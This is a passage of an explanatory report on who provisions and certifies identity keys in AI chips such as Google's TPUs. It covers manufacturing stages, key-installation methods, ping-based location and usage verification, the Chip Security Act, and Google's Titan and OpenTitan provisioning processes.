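# Who installs the identity keys in a company's own AI chips: foundry, developer or independent authority

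## Identity keys and the route from chip design to data center

An identity key is a secret number, unique to one chip, that the chip uses to prove its identity remotely. The chip signs messages with the key, and anyone with the matching public number can check the signature. Phones, SIM cards and server processors have carried such keys for years. The keys now matter for AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, because lawmakers and researchers have proposed that these chips report their location or how much computing they have done. Such a report is of little use unless the recipient knows that a particular, genuine chip produced it.

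Provisioning means installing a chip's identity key during manufacture, or having the chip generate one, and certifying the matching public key. It usually takes place on a contractor's premises. Who controls provisioning matters most when a company designs AI chips for its own use and runs them in its own data centers, as Google does with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Such a company, the developer, orders the chips and later operates the machines whose reports outsiders are supposed to believe.

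### One chip signs one message

A TPU can hold a private key *d*, a random number about 256 bits long, and compute from it a public key, *Q = d·G*. *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve, and *d·G* means *d* copies of *G* added together under the curve's rules of addition. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to compute *d* from *Q*. Together, *d* and *Q* form a key pair, of which the chip keeps *d* secret and can give *Q* to anyone.

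To query the chip, an inspector sends it a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old answer. The chip puts that number and its reply into a message *m* and uses its private key *d* to compute a signature, *s = Sign(d, m)*. The inspector then uses the matching public key *Q* to run *Verify(Q, m, s)*, which succeeds only if someone who knew *d* signed exactly this message. A signed report about the chip's own identity, firmware or state is called an attestation.

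The inspector now knows that whoever answered holds *d*, but not whether *Q* belongs to a TPU or a laptop. Establishing that takes a certificate, which is a short statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a given public key belongs to a given subject. For chips, an endorsement certificate certifies that a public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given type.

To check that statement, the inspector needs the CA's public key and a reason to trust that key, so certificates come in chains. Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, describes a common arrangement. A root key sits offline in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores signing keys and uses them without revealing them. The root key signs a certificate for a second CA, which stays online and signs the certificates of individual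 chips. The inspector starts with the root's public key, which she obtained beforehand and takes on trust. She uses it to check the online CA's certificate, then uses the key in that certificate to check the chip's, and the chip's key to check the signature on *m*.

All of these checks can succeed while the chip is somewhere else. A server in another country that holds a copy of *d* can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's. The chain is also valid if the CA signed a public key whose private half was never inside any chip. Both are cases of false identities, which are certified identity keys that exist outside the chips they are supposed to belong to. Cryptography cannot rule them out after the fact, and whether they exist depends on what people and machines did while the chip was being made.

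### From design to data center

Manufacturers print every chip of one design from the same set of masks, the stencils that lay circuits onto silicon. Each die (the individual piece of silicon) therefore has the same circuits, and a secret unique to one die has to come from something other than the masks. Usually it comes from electrical programming, such as burning tiny one-time fuses. It can also come from minute physical differences between dies, which a circuit called a physically unclonable function converts into a number. Either way, who handles the silicon after printing matters a good deal.

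Google shares the design of its AI chips, called TPUs, with partners. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on April 6, discloses the chip company's long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. Broadcom works on a "turnkey" basis, which means it takes on much of the job, up to and including buying the memory. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) reports that Google changed the division of labor for its training chip, TPU 8t, so that Google designs the die that computes and the Taiwanese firm MediaTek provides the die that moves data in and out. Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026) reports that Marvell, another chip designer, has an expanded agreement for custom products attached to the TPU ecosystem. At this stage there is no chip to install a key in, but the designers settle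 whether the chip will have its own random number generator, who will be able to write to its fuses, and what will lock the fuses afterwards. In a product built from two companies' dies, they also settle whose die holds the key.

**Fabrication.** The foundry, the contractor that fabricates the wafers, handles the silicon next. Broadcom's main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which produced about 95% of the wafers made by Broadcom's contract manufacturers in fiscal 2025, according to Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025). *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (Liu, 2026) relays reports that Google plans to add Samsung as a second foundry. Nobody can program a key into the dies during fabrication because they have no power, but the process creates the physical differences that an unclonable function reads.

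During wafer test, before the wafer is cut into separate dies, a machine lowers fine needles onto each die and switches it on. This is the first practical chance to install a key, since the tester can burn fuses or make the die generate a secret. The foundry or a test contractor holds the wafer at this stage, and the tester's computer can record any data that passes through the needles. Some dies will fail later and be scrapped, possibly with working keys in them.

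**Packaging.** A packaging contractor mounts the dies next to their memory on a shared base. Google has used TSMC's CoWoS packaging since the third TPU generation, and a variant, CoWoS-L, for the seventh and eighth, according to TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026). *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) covered reports that Google had picked Intel's EMIB-T for a coming TPU code-named Humufish. A few weeks later, MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, confirmed that MediaTek is using EMIB-T for its AI chip program, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm, Targeting Google TPU v10* (2026). TSMC can take a CoWoS chip from bare wafer to finished package itself, whereas EMIB-T involves sending another company's wafers to Intel, so one more firm handles the chips. Packaging is mostly mechanical work on unpowered parts, so the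 opportunity to install keys comes during the tests before and after it.

At final test, the packager or a separate test contractor puts the finished chip in a socket and runs it at full function. Keys are often installed at this stage because the chip is complete and will ship if it passes. Packaging and test contractors are called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). Broadcom uses outside firms for most of its packaging and testing, including TSMC, ASE, Foxconn, Amkor and SPIL. That list covers all of Broadcom's chips, so these firms are only likely candidates for the TPUs it supplies. Broadcom also stores most of its product inventory in a warehouse in Malaysia. If a chip can still accept its first key at that point, it is exposed for as long as it is stored there.

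**Board and server assembly.** Electronics manufacturers solder the chips onto boards and build the boards into servers and racks. DIGITIMES has identified the Taiwanese firm Inventec as a supplier for Google's TPU servers. According to a press article on the SemiWiki forum, a weaker source, the North American firm Celestica is Google's primary builder of liquid-cooled racks. Keys can also be installed at this stage. In Richardson's reference process, a test rig presses contacts onto the soldered board and loads a temporary factory program, which sets up the key to the chip's private memory. The factory then erases the program. Boards sometimes travel to another country between these steps, and Richardson suggests asking any manufacturer how far and for how long a board travels before someone locks it against changes.

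The developer receives the chip at the data center and could create an identity key when the chip is first powered on, but by then only the operator is present to see that the key is inside a TPU.

### Three ways to make the key, and who could hold a copy

Richardson's taxonomy is a working draft from the Internet Research Task Force, which does longer-term research alongside the group that writes internet standards. It names methods of installing keys and deliberately does not rank them. The draft covers connected devices in general, but its three basic methods apply to AI chips with little change.

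In on-chip generation (called the "avocado" method, after the fruit's big internal seed), the chip draws its own random number, stores the private key permanently and exports only the public key. The factory sends the public key and a serial number to the CA, which returns a certificate. The chip then sets a flag or burns a fuse so that it never generates a second key. If this works, nobody holds a copy of the private key. But if the chip draws predictable numbers, others can work out the key. Richardson gives the example of an attack in which researchers factored keys from certified smart cards. The assembly line may also have to wait for the CA to answer.

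The public key also has to reach the CA unaltered, though it doesn't need to be secret. A compromised test computer could generate its own key pair and submit the public key from that pair under a chip's serial number, and the CA would then certify a key that no chip holds.

In injection (the "broccoli" method), factory equipment generates the key pair and writes the private key into the chip. This has advantages for production: the equipment can have a better source of randomness than the chip, the certificate authority (CA) can issue certificates in advance, and a broken connection to the CA does not stop the line. But every private key passes through the factory's equipment, where an employee or intruder could keep copies. A factory can shorten this exposure by installing each key immediately and never storing it, though it then loses much of the convenience.

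In the "carrot" method, the silicon supplier puts a random secret seed, typically at least 256 bits, into each chip and sends the same seed to the manufacturer over a secure channel, often in batches by courier. The chip and the manufacturer each feed the seed into the same generator and get the same key pair. The manufacturer certifies the public key, perhaps in a different country from the factory, and is then supposed to destroy the private key and the seed. Until it does, it can sign as the chip. The silicon supplier can too if it kept the seed, as can anyone who copied the batch in transit. For an in-house AI chip, the developer would typically be the manufacturer in this scheme, and a foundry or test contractor would be the silicon supplier.

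Many chips derive their identity key from a unique device secret (UDS), a random number fixed in each chip. This counts as on-chip generation if the chip generated the number internally and no one can read it. If a tester wrote the number into the chip, or someone recorded it, other parties can also derive the key.

### Knowing the key, signing the certificate, keeping the register

The methods above determine only who knows the private key, which is one of three powers over a chip's identity. People who discuss chip security often treat it as the only one.

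Whoever knows a chip's private key can impersonate that chip. The harm is limited to the chips whose keys leaked, which may be one chip or a whole factory's output.

Whoever controls the signing key of the certificate authority (CA) can certify a false identity without knowing any chip's secret. The CA can make a key pair on an ordinary computer and certify it as chip number 5,000, whether or not that chip exists. Richardson distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the CA's private key leaks, an attacker can invent identities or impersonate any specific device, and the whole system is no longer secure. If someone tricks the CA into signing a certificate it should not have signed, the incident is serious, but the key is still secret and the CA need not start again from scratch. In both cases the owner is honest and has been robbed or deceived. Neither covers an owner who chooses to certify a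 key that is in no chip, which is the case outsiders have most reason to worry about with in-house AI chips.

The keeper of the register, the list of genuine chips with their serial numbers and public keys, holds the third power. Richardson mentions the register only in passing, as the manufacturer's "asset database", but it deserves more weight. A keeper who also receives production counts from the foundry and the test contractors can notice when there are more certificates than working chips, and can remove scrapped or stolen chips from the list. A dishonest keeper can leave real chips off the list, without needing a private key or a forged certificate, so that no one ever requests a report from them.

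Different parties can hold these powers over the same chip. Richardson describes suppliers of secure elements, small security chips that arrive with keys already inside. Such a supplier may load its own generic certificates, run a certificate authority (CA) for the customer, or connect over a network to the customer's CA. The factory and the secrecy of the key are the same in each case, and only the certificate's signer differs. A company can therefore truthfully say that "the private key never leaves the chip" without establishing who could certify a chip that does not exist.

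### Three arrangements, and the trouble with in-house chips

In foundry-held provisioning, a manufacturing contractor, which may be the foundry or a packaging and test firm, controls both the installation and certification of keys. In developer-held provisioning, the company that designed the chip and will operate it controls both. In independent-authority provisioning, an outside body that neither makes nor runs the chip controls both. This could be a government agency or a government-appointed organization.

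The label depends on who controls provisioning, not on where it happens. If a developer places its own HSM on a contractor's test floor, sealed so that the contractor can use it only as the developer allows, provisioning is still developer-held. Real systems also mix the arrangements. For example, a contractor may install keys that the developer certifies. In such cases, identifying who holds each of the three powers is more informative than arguing about the label.

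When one company buys chips from another, outsiders have some protection against false identities because the buyer did not sign the chips' certificates. A cloud provider that runs Nvidia's processors, for example, could pass off a false identity only by extracting a key from a chip or getting help from Nvidia, a separate company with its own reputation at stake. This protection is imperfect, since suppliers like to please large customers.

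When a developer installs the identity keys in its own chips, no separate company controls the keys, so a developer with a reason to misreport a chip's location could also make the false report pass inspection. Suppose it wants a chip that is abroad to appear to be in Oregon. If its provisioning method left it a copy of the chip's private key, it could keep that copy on a server in Oregon. Or it could certify a new key and register it under the chip's number. The inspector's checks would succeed either way, and an honest developer would have no cryptographic way to show that it had done neither.

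Google still keeps most of its TPUs for in-house use but has begun to sell some, as Ghoshal reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). The AI company Anthropic is to get access, through Broadcom, to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing capacity from 2027. Outside customers have their own reasons to want proof of what a chip is and what it is running, and Google already relies on another company for part of that proof. Its first TPU product for confidential computing, which is meant to shield a customer's data even from the operator, pairs the TPU 8t with AMD host processors rather than Google's own Axion processors. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026), the likely reason is that Google's audited software for this purpose runs only on the type of processor that AMD and Intel make. AMD can vouch for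 the processor it made, but the TPU needs its own identity key, certified by someone else.

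## Location and usage reports from AI chips, and what the Chip Security Act asks for

Governments want AI chips to report their location mainly because of smuggling. US export rules bar exports of the most powerful chips to China, and smugglers evade them by shipping through third countries. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, and they are then relabeled and shipped to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion. But on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal,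 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### Timing a signed reply

Satellite navigation is a poor fit for this job. GPS signals often fail to get through data center walls, and an operator can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. This method, ping-based location verification, needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. One check has four steps:

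1. The landmark server draws a fresh random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its identity key and sends the signature back.
3. The server notes the time of arrival, then checks the signature and the chip's endorsement certificate.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

A round-trip time *t* gives a maximum distance of *d = v·t / 2*, where *v* is the speed of the signal, divided by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signer is at most 200,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 400 km away.

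The true distance is usually much shorter because cables take detours, routers hold messages briefly, and the chip needs time to compute a signature. If signing took 1 of the 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km, but the limit stays at 400 km unless the signing time is known. The chip cannot look nearer by answering early, because it has to sign a number that it has not yet received. However, an operator could keep the chip somewhat farther away than 400 km by using a faster link, since radio travels through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious inspector would use that speed in the formula and conclude only that the signer is within 600 km.

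Even a limit this loose is useful against smuggling. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and that it could be added to chips fairly cheaply with software alone. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips with rented Google cloud servers, so the network might not need new machines.

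### A copied key passes the test

Suppose a developer has registered a chip at its data center in Finland, but the chip is 6,000 km away. A landmark server in Helsinki sends a challenge. If only the chip holds the private key, the developer has to forward the challenge over those 6,000 km and bring the signature back, which takes at least 60 milliseconds through fiber. A reply from the registered data center should take only 2 or 3 milliseconds, so the check fails.

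Suppose that someone kept a copy of the key when the factory installed it and put it on an ordinary computer in the Finnish data center. That computer signs the challenge at once, and its reply reaches the Helsinki server on time. The timing correctly shows that the signer is nearby, and the signature is valid, but the computer produced it instead of the chip. More landmark servers would not help, since each would measure its distance to the same computer. A developer that controls the certificate authority (CA) could get the same result by certifying a new key.

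An inspector can't count on catching two machines answering with the same key, because the operator decides which messages reach the real chip and can cut that chip off. A visit to the data center would work better if the inspector made a particular chip sign a message in front of her while it was disconnected from everything else.

### Reports on how much a chip has computed

The same key can sign a usage report, which records how much work a chip did over a period, such as a week. A counter in the chip adds up arithmetic operations. At the end of the period, the chip's firmware combines the count, the start and end times and the inspector's fresh random number into one message, and the chip signs it.

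Suppose a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 6 × 10²⁰ per week. If it reports 3 × 10²⁰ operations for a week, it ran at half capacity. If 10,000 such chips send the same report, the site performed 3 × 10²⁴ operations that week, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take it about 33 weeks. An inspector with accurate reports from every chip could therefore work out the largest model the site could have trained.

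A copied key makes it easier to fake a usage report than a location check. The real chip can run at full load, cut off from the inspector, while another computer uses the copied key to sign a report of almost no activity. That computer can be anywhere, because nobody times the reply. Requiring each chip to report its total usage since manufacture would not expose the fraud, since the other computer can start from the last reported total and add a little each week. Separately, firmware could misreport the count even if the key is safe.

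### Who runs the servers

Nvidia already operates a similar system called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's machines streams measurements to a cloud service, while a separate attestation service confirms that each chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. The program estimates location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia-operated servers, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters. Attestation within Fleet Intelligence works only on the two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although the ping demonstration used the older H100.

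On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). Nvidia makes the chips, vouches for them and runs the servers, but the neocloud operates the data center. If Google built the same system for the TPUs in its own data centers, it would do all four jobs itself.

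*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods of location verification on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Ping-based verification, with physical inspections to follow up leads, came out best, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen expect a system to have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. They also warn that the method has serious shortcomings, which they think policymakers have largely overlooked. A ping can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times account of CSET's findings relayed by Voltgrid News, so it cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers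 apart. It also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods during a test period, after which BIS could mandate the best ones. It also wants one party to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands. That party could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

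An independent server operator would stop a developer from inventing round-trip times but would have no control over identity keys. If the developer is also the certificate authority, an honest operator can precisely measure the distance to a device with a false identity. Physical inspections might not catch this either, because CSET proposes them for investigating leads, and a device that responds on time with a copied key produces no lead.

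### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

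Huizenga then offered a revised text for the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data center chips that go abroad, to verify whether they have ended up in a forbidden country. It would accept ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server, periodic audits or inventories at the approved site, or periodic confirmations by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could also accept other methods that give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

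The Chip Security Act's deadlines have become longer since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's March text with the original. Huizenga's June amendment keeps the longer deadlines and loosens one more requirement.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sent abroad must have a mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
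| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | One year, but Commerce may leave the reporting duty out |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

In the slowest case, stronger mechanisms would arrive four years after the law. The June amendment ties the first requirement to recommendations that Commerce itself would send to Congress within 210 days, whereas the March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits.

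By July 2026 a move was under way to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the defense bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, signed off on December 3, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". As of December 4 the negotiators had not released the final text, which could still differ from the June amendment, and neither chamber had voted on it.

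### What the Act would mean for a developer's own chips

The June amendment would apply to a developer that sends its own chips to its own data centers abroad. The requirement takes effect when a chip is exported, moved from one foreign country to another or transferred within one. The amendment uses the definition of an export in existing law, which includes shipping a chip out of the United States even without a sale, and it has no exemption for a company's own use. It also covers chips "designed or marketed" for data centers, so a TPU that Google never offers for sale can qualify if its performance puts it in one of the listed export classes. It is less clear whether US law covers a TPU shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Finland, because that depends on other export rules.

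However, such a developer could comply easily. The US company's periodic "attestations" under the amendment are its own statements about its inventory and need no signature from any chip. Commerce would first have to find that the company keeps continuous and secure control of its chips, including their repair and disposal. A large US cloud company that runs its own chips in its own buildings would be among the strongest candidates. This approach makes sense if the concern is a shell company in Malaysia, but it offers little protection against the developer itself, because the evidence is the developer's own word.

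The amendment contains nothing about identity keys, certificates or provisioning. Several of its provisions nevertheless affect who might control them:

- The requirements would not apply to a company that fabricates chips unless it also designs them. TSMC would therefore have no duties for a TPU's security mechanism, and the duties would fall on the companies that design, ship or operate the chip.
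- Commerce would not have to mandate any location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. If a chip has no suitable place to keep a key, the Act would not oblige anyone to add one.
- Commerce could keep a record of chips abroad, with the location and current user of each, and could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in design or manufacture.

Such a record would give the government its own version of the register, which Commerce could check against contractors' production counts. But the power is optional, which Rehman considers a mistake. It also covers only chips sent abroad, as do the Act's requirements. A developer that wanted to hide a chip overseas could list it as installed in Oregon, and nobody would have a reason under the Act to ping it.

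### Whether chips can do this yet

The chip industry has opposed the bill partly on technical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), of which Nvidia is a member, and other trade groups asked the committee to conduct a full feasibility review before legislating. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied that no such change was needed because, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contain the necessary key. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that the work could take as little as six months.

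The SIA was still calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him the opposite in private, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would make its own location tool mandatory for some customers.

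The sponsors seem to have been right about basic feasibility, at least for Nvidia's newest chips. It is less clear whether the method can withstand a determined opponent. Well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, according to a Tech Times account relayed by Voltgrid News. Nvidia's experience is also limited evidence about TPUs, because Google would need its own keys, certificates and checking service for them.

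The industry also objects that foreign buyers may not trust chips that report to the US government, and that some could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The June amendment partly addresses this by not requiring a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, but it doesn't help buyers who don't want the US government to know where their chips are.

### Recognizing the silicon instead of the key

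A physical fingerprint would identify a chip without a stored key. Like a physically unclonable function, it uses small differences between dies that affect how fast their circuits switch and how much power they draw. Someone measures these properties when the chip is new and files the results under its serial number. An inspector later repeats the measurements and compares them with the original results, without deriving a key.

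The readings shift with temperature, voltage and age, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance. Too little would reject genuine chips, and too much would let one chip pass for another. A large fleet makes this harder. If two different chips match by accident once in 10,000 comparisons, a search through a list of 100,000 chips will turn up about ten wrong matches. Checking a chip against a single claimed serial number is much easier because it takes only one comparison.

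Fingerprints are also harder to check remotely. The readings reach the inspector through the operator's computers, and the operator could record a chip's responses and replay them later. To prevent this, she would have to vary the test each time in ways the operator could not predict. Fingerprints therefore look more practical for site visits, where she can use her own equipment to check whether the chip in the rack is the one on the list.

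She would still depend on whoever took the first measurements. A developer that compiled the list could file one chip's readings under another chip's number. To prevent that, an outsider would have to measure the chips as they came off the line. This would probably happen at final test, on the same contractor's floor where factories often install the keys.

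## Google's Titan and OpenTitan: the developer certifies its own chips

Google puts a small security chip called Titan on the servers, network equipment and other hardware in its data centers. Titan does no AI computing, but Google can pair it with a chip that does. Each Titan makes its own identity key on a contractor's test floor, using equipment that Google controls, and Google then certifies the key. This is developer-held provisioning, and Google has published much more about it than about the keys in its TPUs.

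Google began shipping devices with dedicated security chips in 2009 and at first bought them from suppliers. The suppliers gave customers little or no access to their source code, and by 2014 Google had concluded that it needed its own design, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Google's Titan chip sits between a machine's main processor and the memory that holds the first software the processor runs. When the machine powers on, the Titan keeps the processor from starting until it has checked the signature on that software. Google's systems also use the Titan's identity key to recognize the machine.

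### A locked room at the test contractor

New Titans go to a secure room inside a packaging and test contractor's (OSAT's) building, as described in Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025. Four cameras watch the room, and its badge-controlled door should open only in emergencies. Nobody is inside while the machines work. Chips enter through an enclosure in one wall, and the process then runs automatically:

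1. A handler presses the new chip onto a "bed of nails", a set of contacts that supply power and carry data.
2. A second Titan attached to the handler, called the Scribe, sends the new chip its provisioning firmware. The new chip checks the firmware's signature with a public key fixed in its read-only memory.
3. The new chip draws a random number from its own generator and burns it into its fuses. This is its unique device secret (UDS), from which it derives all its later keys. The Scribe never learns the number.
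4. The new chip derives a key pair and puts the public key into a short record, the personalization manifest. It authenticates the manifest with a "class key" that is part of the circuit design.
5. The Scribe reads the manifest, signs it with a key of its own and sends it to Google's register of genuine chips.

When a machine with a Titan later joins Google's network, Google's systems look for the chip's public key in the register. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes an offline certificate authority (CA) whose keys protect the contents of the register. A Titan can send the CA a certificate request, which a group of Google's identity administrators checks against the register before the CA issues a certificate.

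Savagaonkar and Porter also wrote that the manufacturing process stores in the register each chip's "unique keying material", a term that could include secrets. In the more specific 2025 account, the secret stays in the chip and the manifest contains the public key. Either the earliest Titans worked differently or the first description was imprecise.

### What each step prevents, and who could still cheat

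Each Titan generates its own secret, so the contractor has no secrets to copy. But the chip will run any provisioning firmware that has a valid signature, and firmware that produced predictable "random" numbers would let its author work out every key. Google keeps the signing key for Titan's regular firmware in an offline HSM that no employee can use alone. If it protects the signing key for the provisioning firmware the same way, a rogue engineer could not sign such firmware without help, though Google as a company still could.

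The class key prevents someone from writing a manifest on a laptop and passing it off as one from a chip. It is a weak secret because every chip of a given design has the same one. Google's designers could know it, the foundry receives a layout that contains it, and a skilled laboratory might extract it from a finished chip. Anyone who has the key still needs a Scribe's signature.

The Scribe's signature shows that a manifest came through one particular machine. Stealing that machine would achieve little, because a Scribe holds its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power fails. Each time it starts, it has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt the copy. Epoxy with unique markings covers the Scribe, so that tampering leaves traces.

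A better attack would leave the Scribe where it is and give it a fake chip. Someone who knew the class key could build a device that looks like a Titan and slip it in with the real ones. The Scribe would then sign a manifest for a key that the attacker already knows. The attacker would need both the design secret and access to the chips at the test contractor. Counting the chips that enter and leave the room might expose the attack.

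Google registers each new Scribe's signing key at an in-person ceremony, which requires a *k*-of-*n* quorum: at least *k* people out of an authorized group of *n* must take part. Google does not give the numbers or the method in its description. One standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. For *k* = 3, it hides a secret *s* in a random curve,

*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x²*,

and gives person number *i* the value *f(i)*. (The calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) Any three people can reconstruct the curve from their three points and read off *f(0) = s*. Two people learn nothing about *s*, because a curve of this kind passes through their two points for every possible secret. In a group of five, two members could be dishonest without being able to act, and two could lose their shares without locking everyone else out.

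The quorum prevents a single Google employee from registering a Scribe at home and using it to certify chips that don't exist. A quorum of administrators must also approve certificate requests. Neither requirement stops *k* people who agree with each other or are following the same instruction from their employer.

### OpenTitan, a public design for the same job

Google and a group of companies and universities began OpenTitan in 2018 to produce a security chip with a public design. lowRISC, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England, hosts the project. The chipmaker Nuvoton makes the first production version, which is already in Chromebooks. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the company expected in March 2026 to deploy the chip in its own data centers later that year.

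Companies can buy OpenTitan chips or have their own made, so the documentation refers to roles instead of companies. The Silicon Creator has the chip made and certifies the chip's first identity. The Silicon Owner runs its own software on the chip and can certify a second identity with its own certificate authority. If Google takes both roles, the developer controls provisioning. A buyer of finished chips relies on the seller's certificate as evidence that they are genuine. Google's two announcements about Nuvoton's chips do not identify the Silicon Creator.

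OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes the process in much more detail than Google has published for Titan. The contractor's test machine is connected to the new chip and relays all the chip's messages. A nearby provisioning appliance, a server with an HSM, can sign endorsement certificates. Apart from the chip, it is the only device on the factory floor trusted with secrets. One cloud service authenticates the appliance and sends it the necessary secrets in encrypted form, and another keeps the register.

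### Tokens that lock a chip between factories

An OpenTitan chip leaves the foundry locked, and it takes a secret number called a token to open it. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines four:

| Token | Same in every chip? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| RAW_UNLOCK | Yes | Opens a new chip for its first tests |
| TEST_UNLOCK | The Silicon Creator decides | Reopens a chip that was locked for transport |
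| TEST_EXIT | The Silicon Creator decides | Ends testing and moves the chip to an operational state |
| RMA_UNLOCK | No, unique to each chip | Reopens debugging on a chip returned as faulty |

Each token is 128 bits long, and a chip permits at most 24 changes of state, including failed attempts. A thief who guessed at random would succeed with a probability of at most 24 / 2¹²⁸, or less than one in 10³⁷. The chip counts each attempt before it checks the token, so cutting the power after a wrong guess does not restore the attempt. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip also applies a one-way function to each token and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who read the stored value from the circuit layout would therefore not have the token.

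The tokens protect wafers and chips from theft in transit between sites. They offer less protection against the contractors, because the test machine delivers them to each chip unencrypted and could record them. OpenTitan limits the damage by having the hardware reject the root secrets behind the identity key until the TEST_EXIT token has moved the chip from a test state to an operational state. In the normal production state, all debugging access is off.

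The RMA_UNLOCK token turns that access back on, which could otherwise let someone steal the key. To prevent this, the chip first erases its owner's data. It also uses its current state to calculate its keys, so once access is back on, the chip derives different keys and can no longer sign with the old ones.

### The messages that install a key

OpenTitan supports both injection and on-chip generation. Injection works as follows:

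1. The test machine reads the chip's serial number and, if the tokens differ from chip to chip, gets the right ones from the appliance.
2. It unlocks the chip, moves it out of the test state and loads the provisioning software. The chip checks the software's signature against public keys in its read-only memory.
3. The chip makes a temporary key pair and sends out the public key and its serial number, together with an authentication tag.
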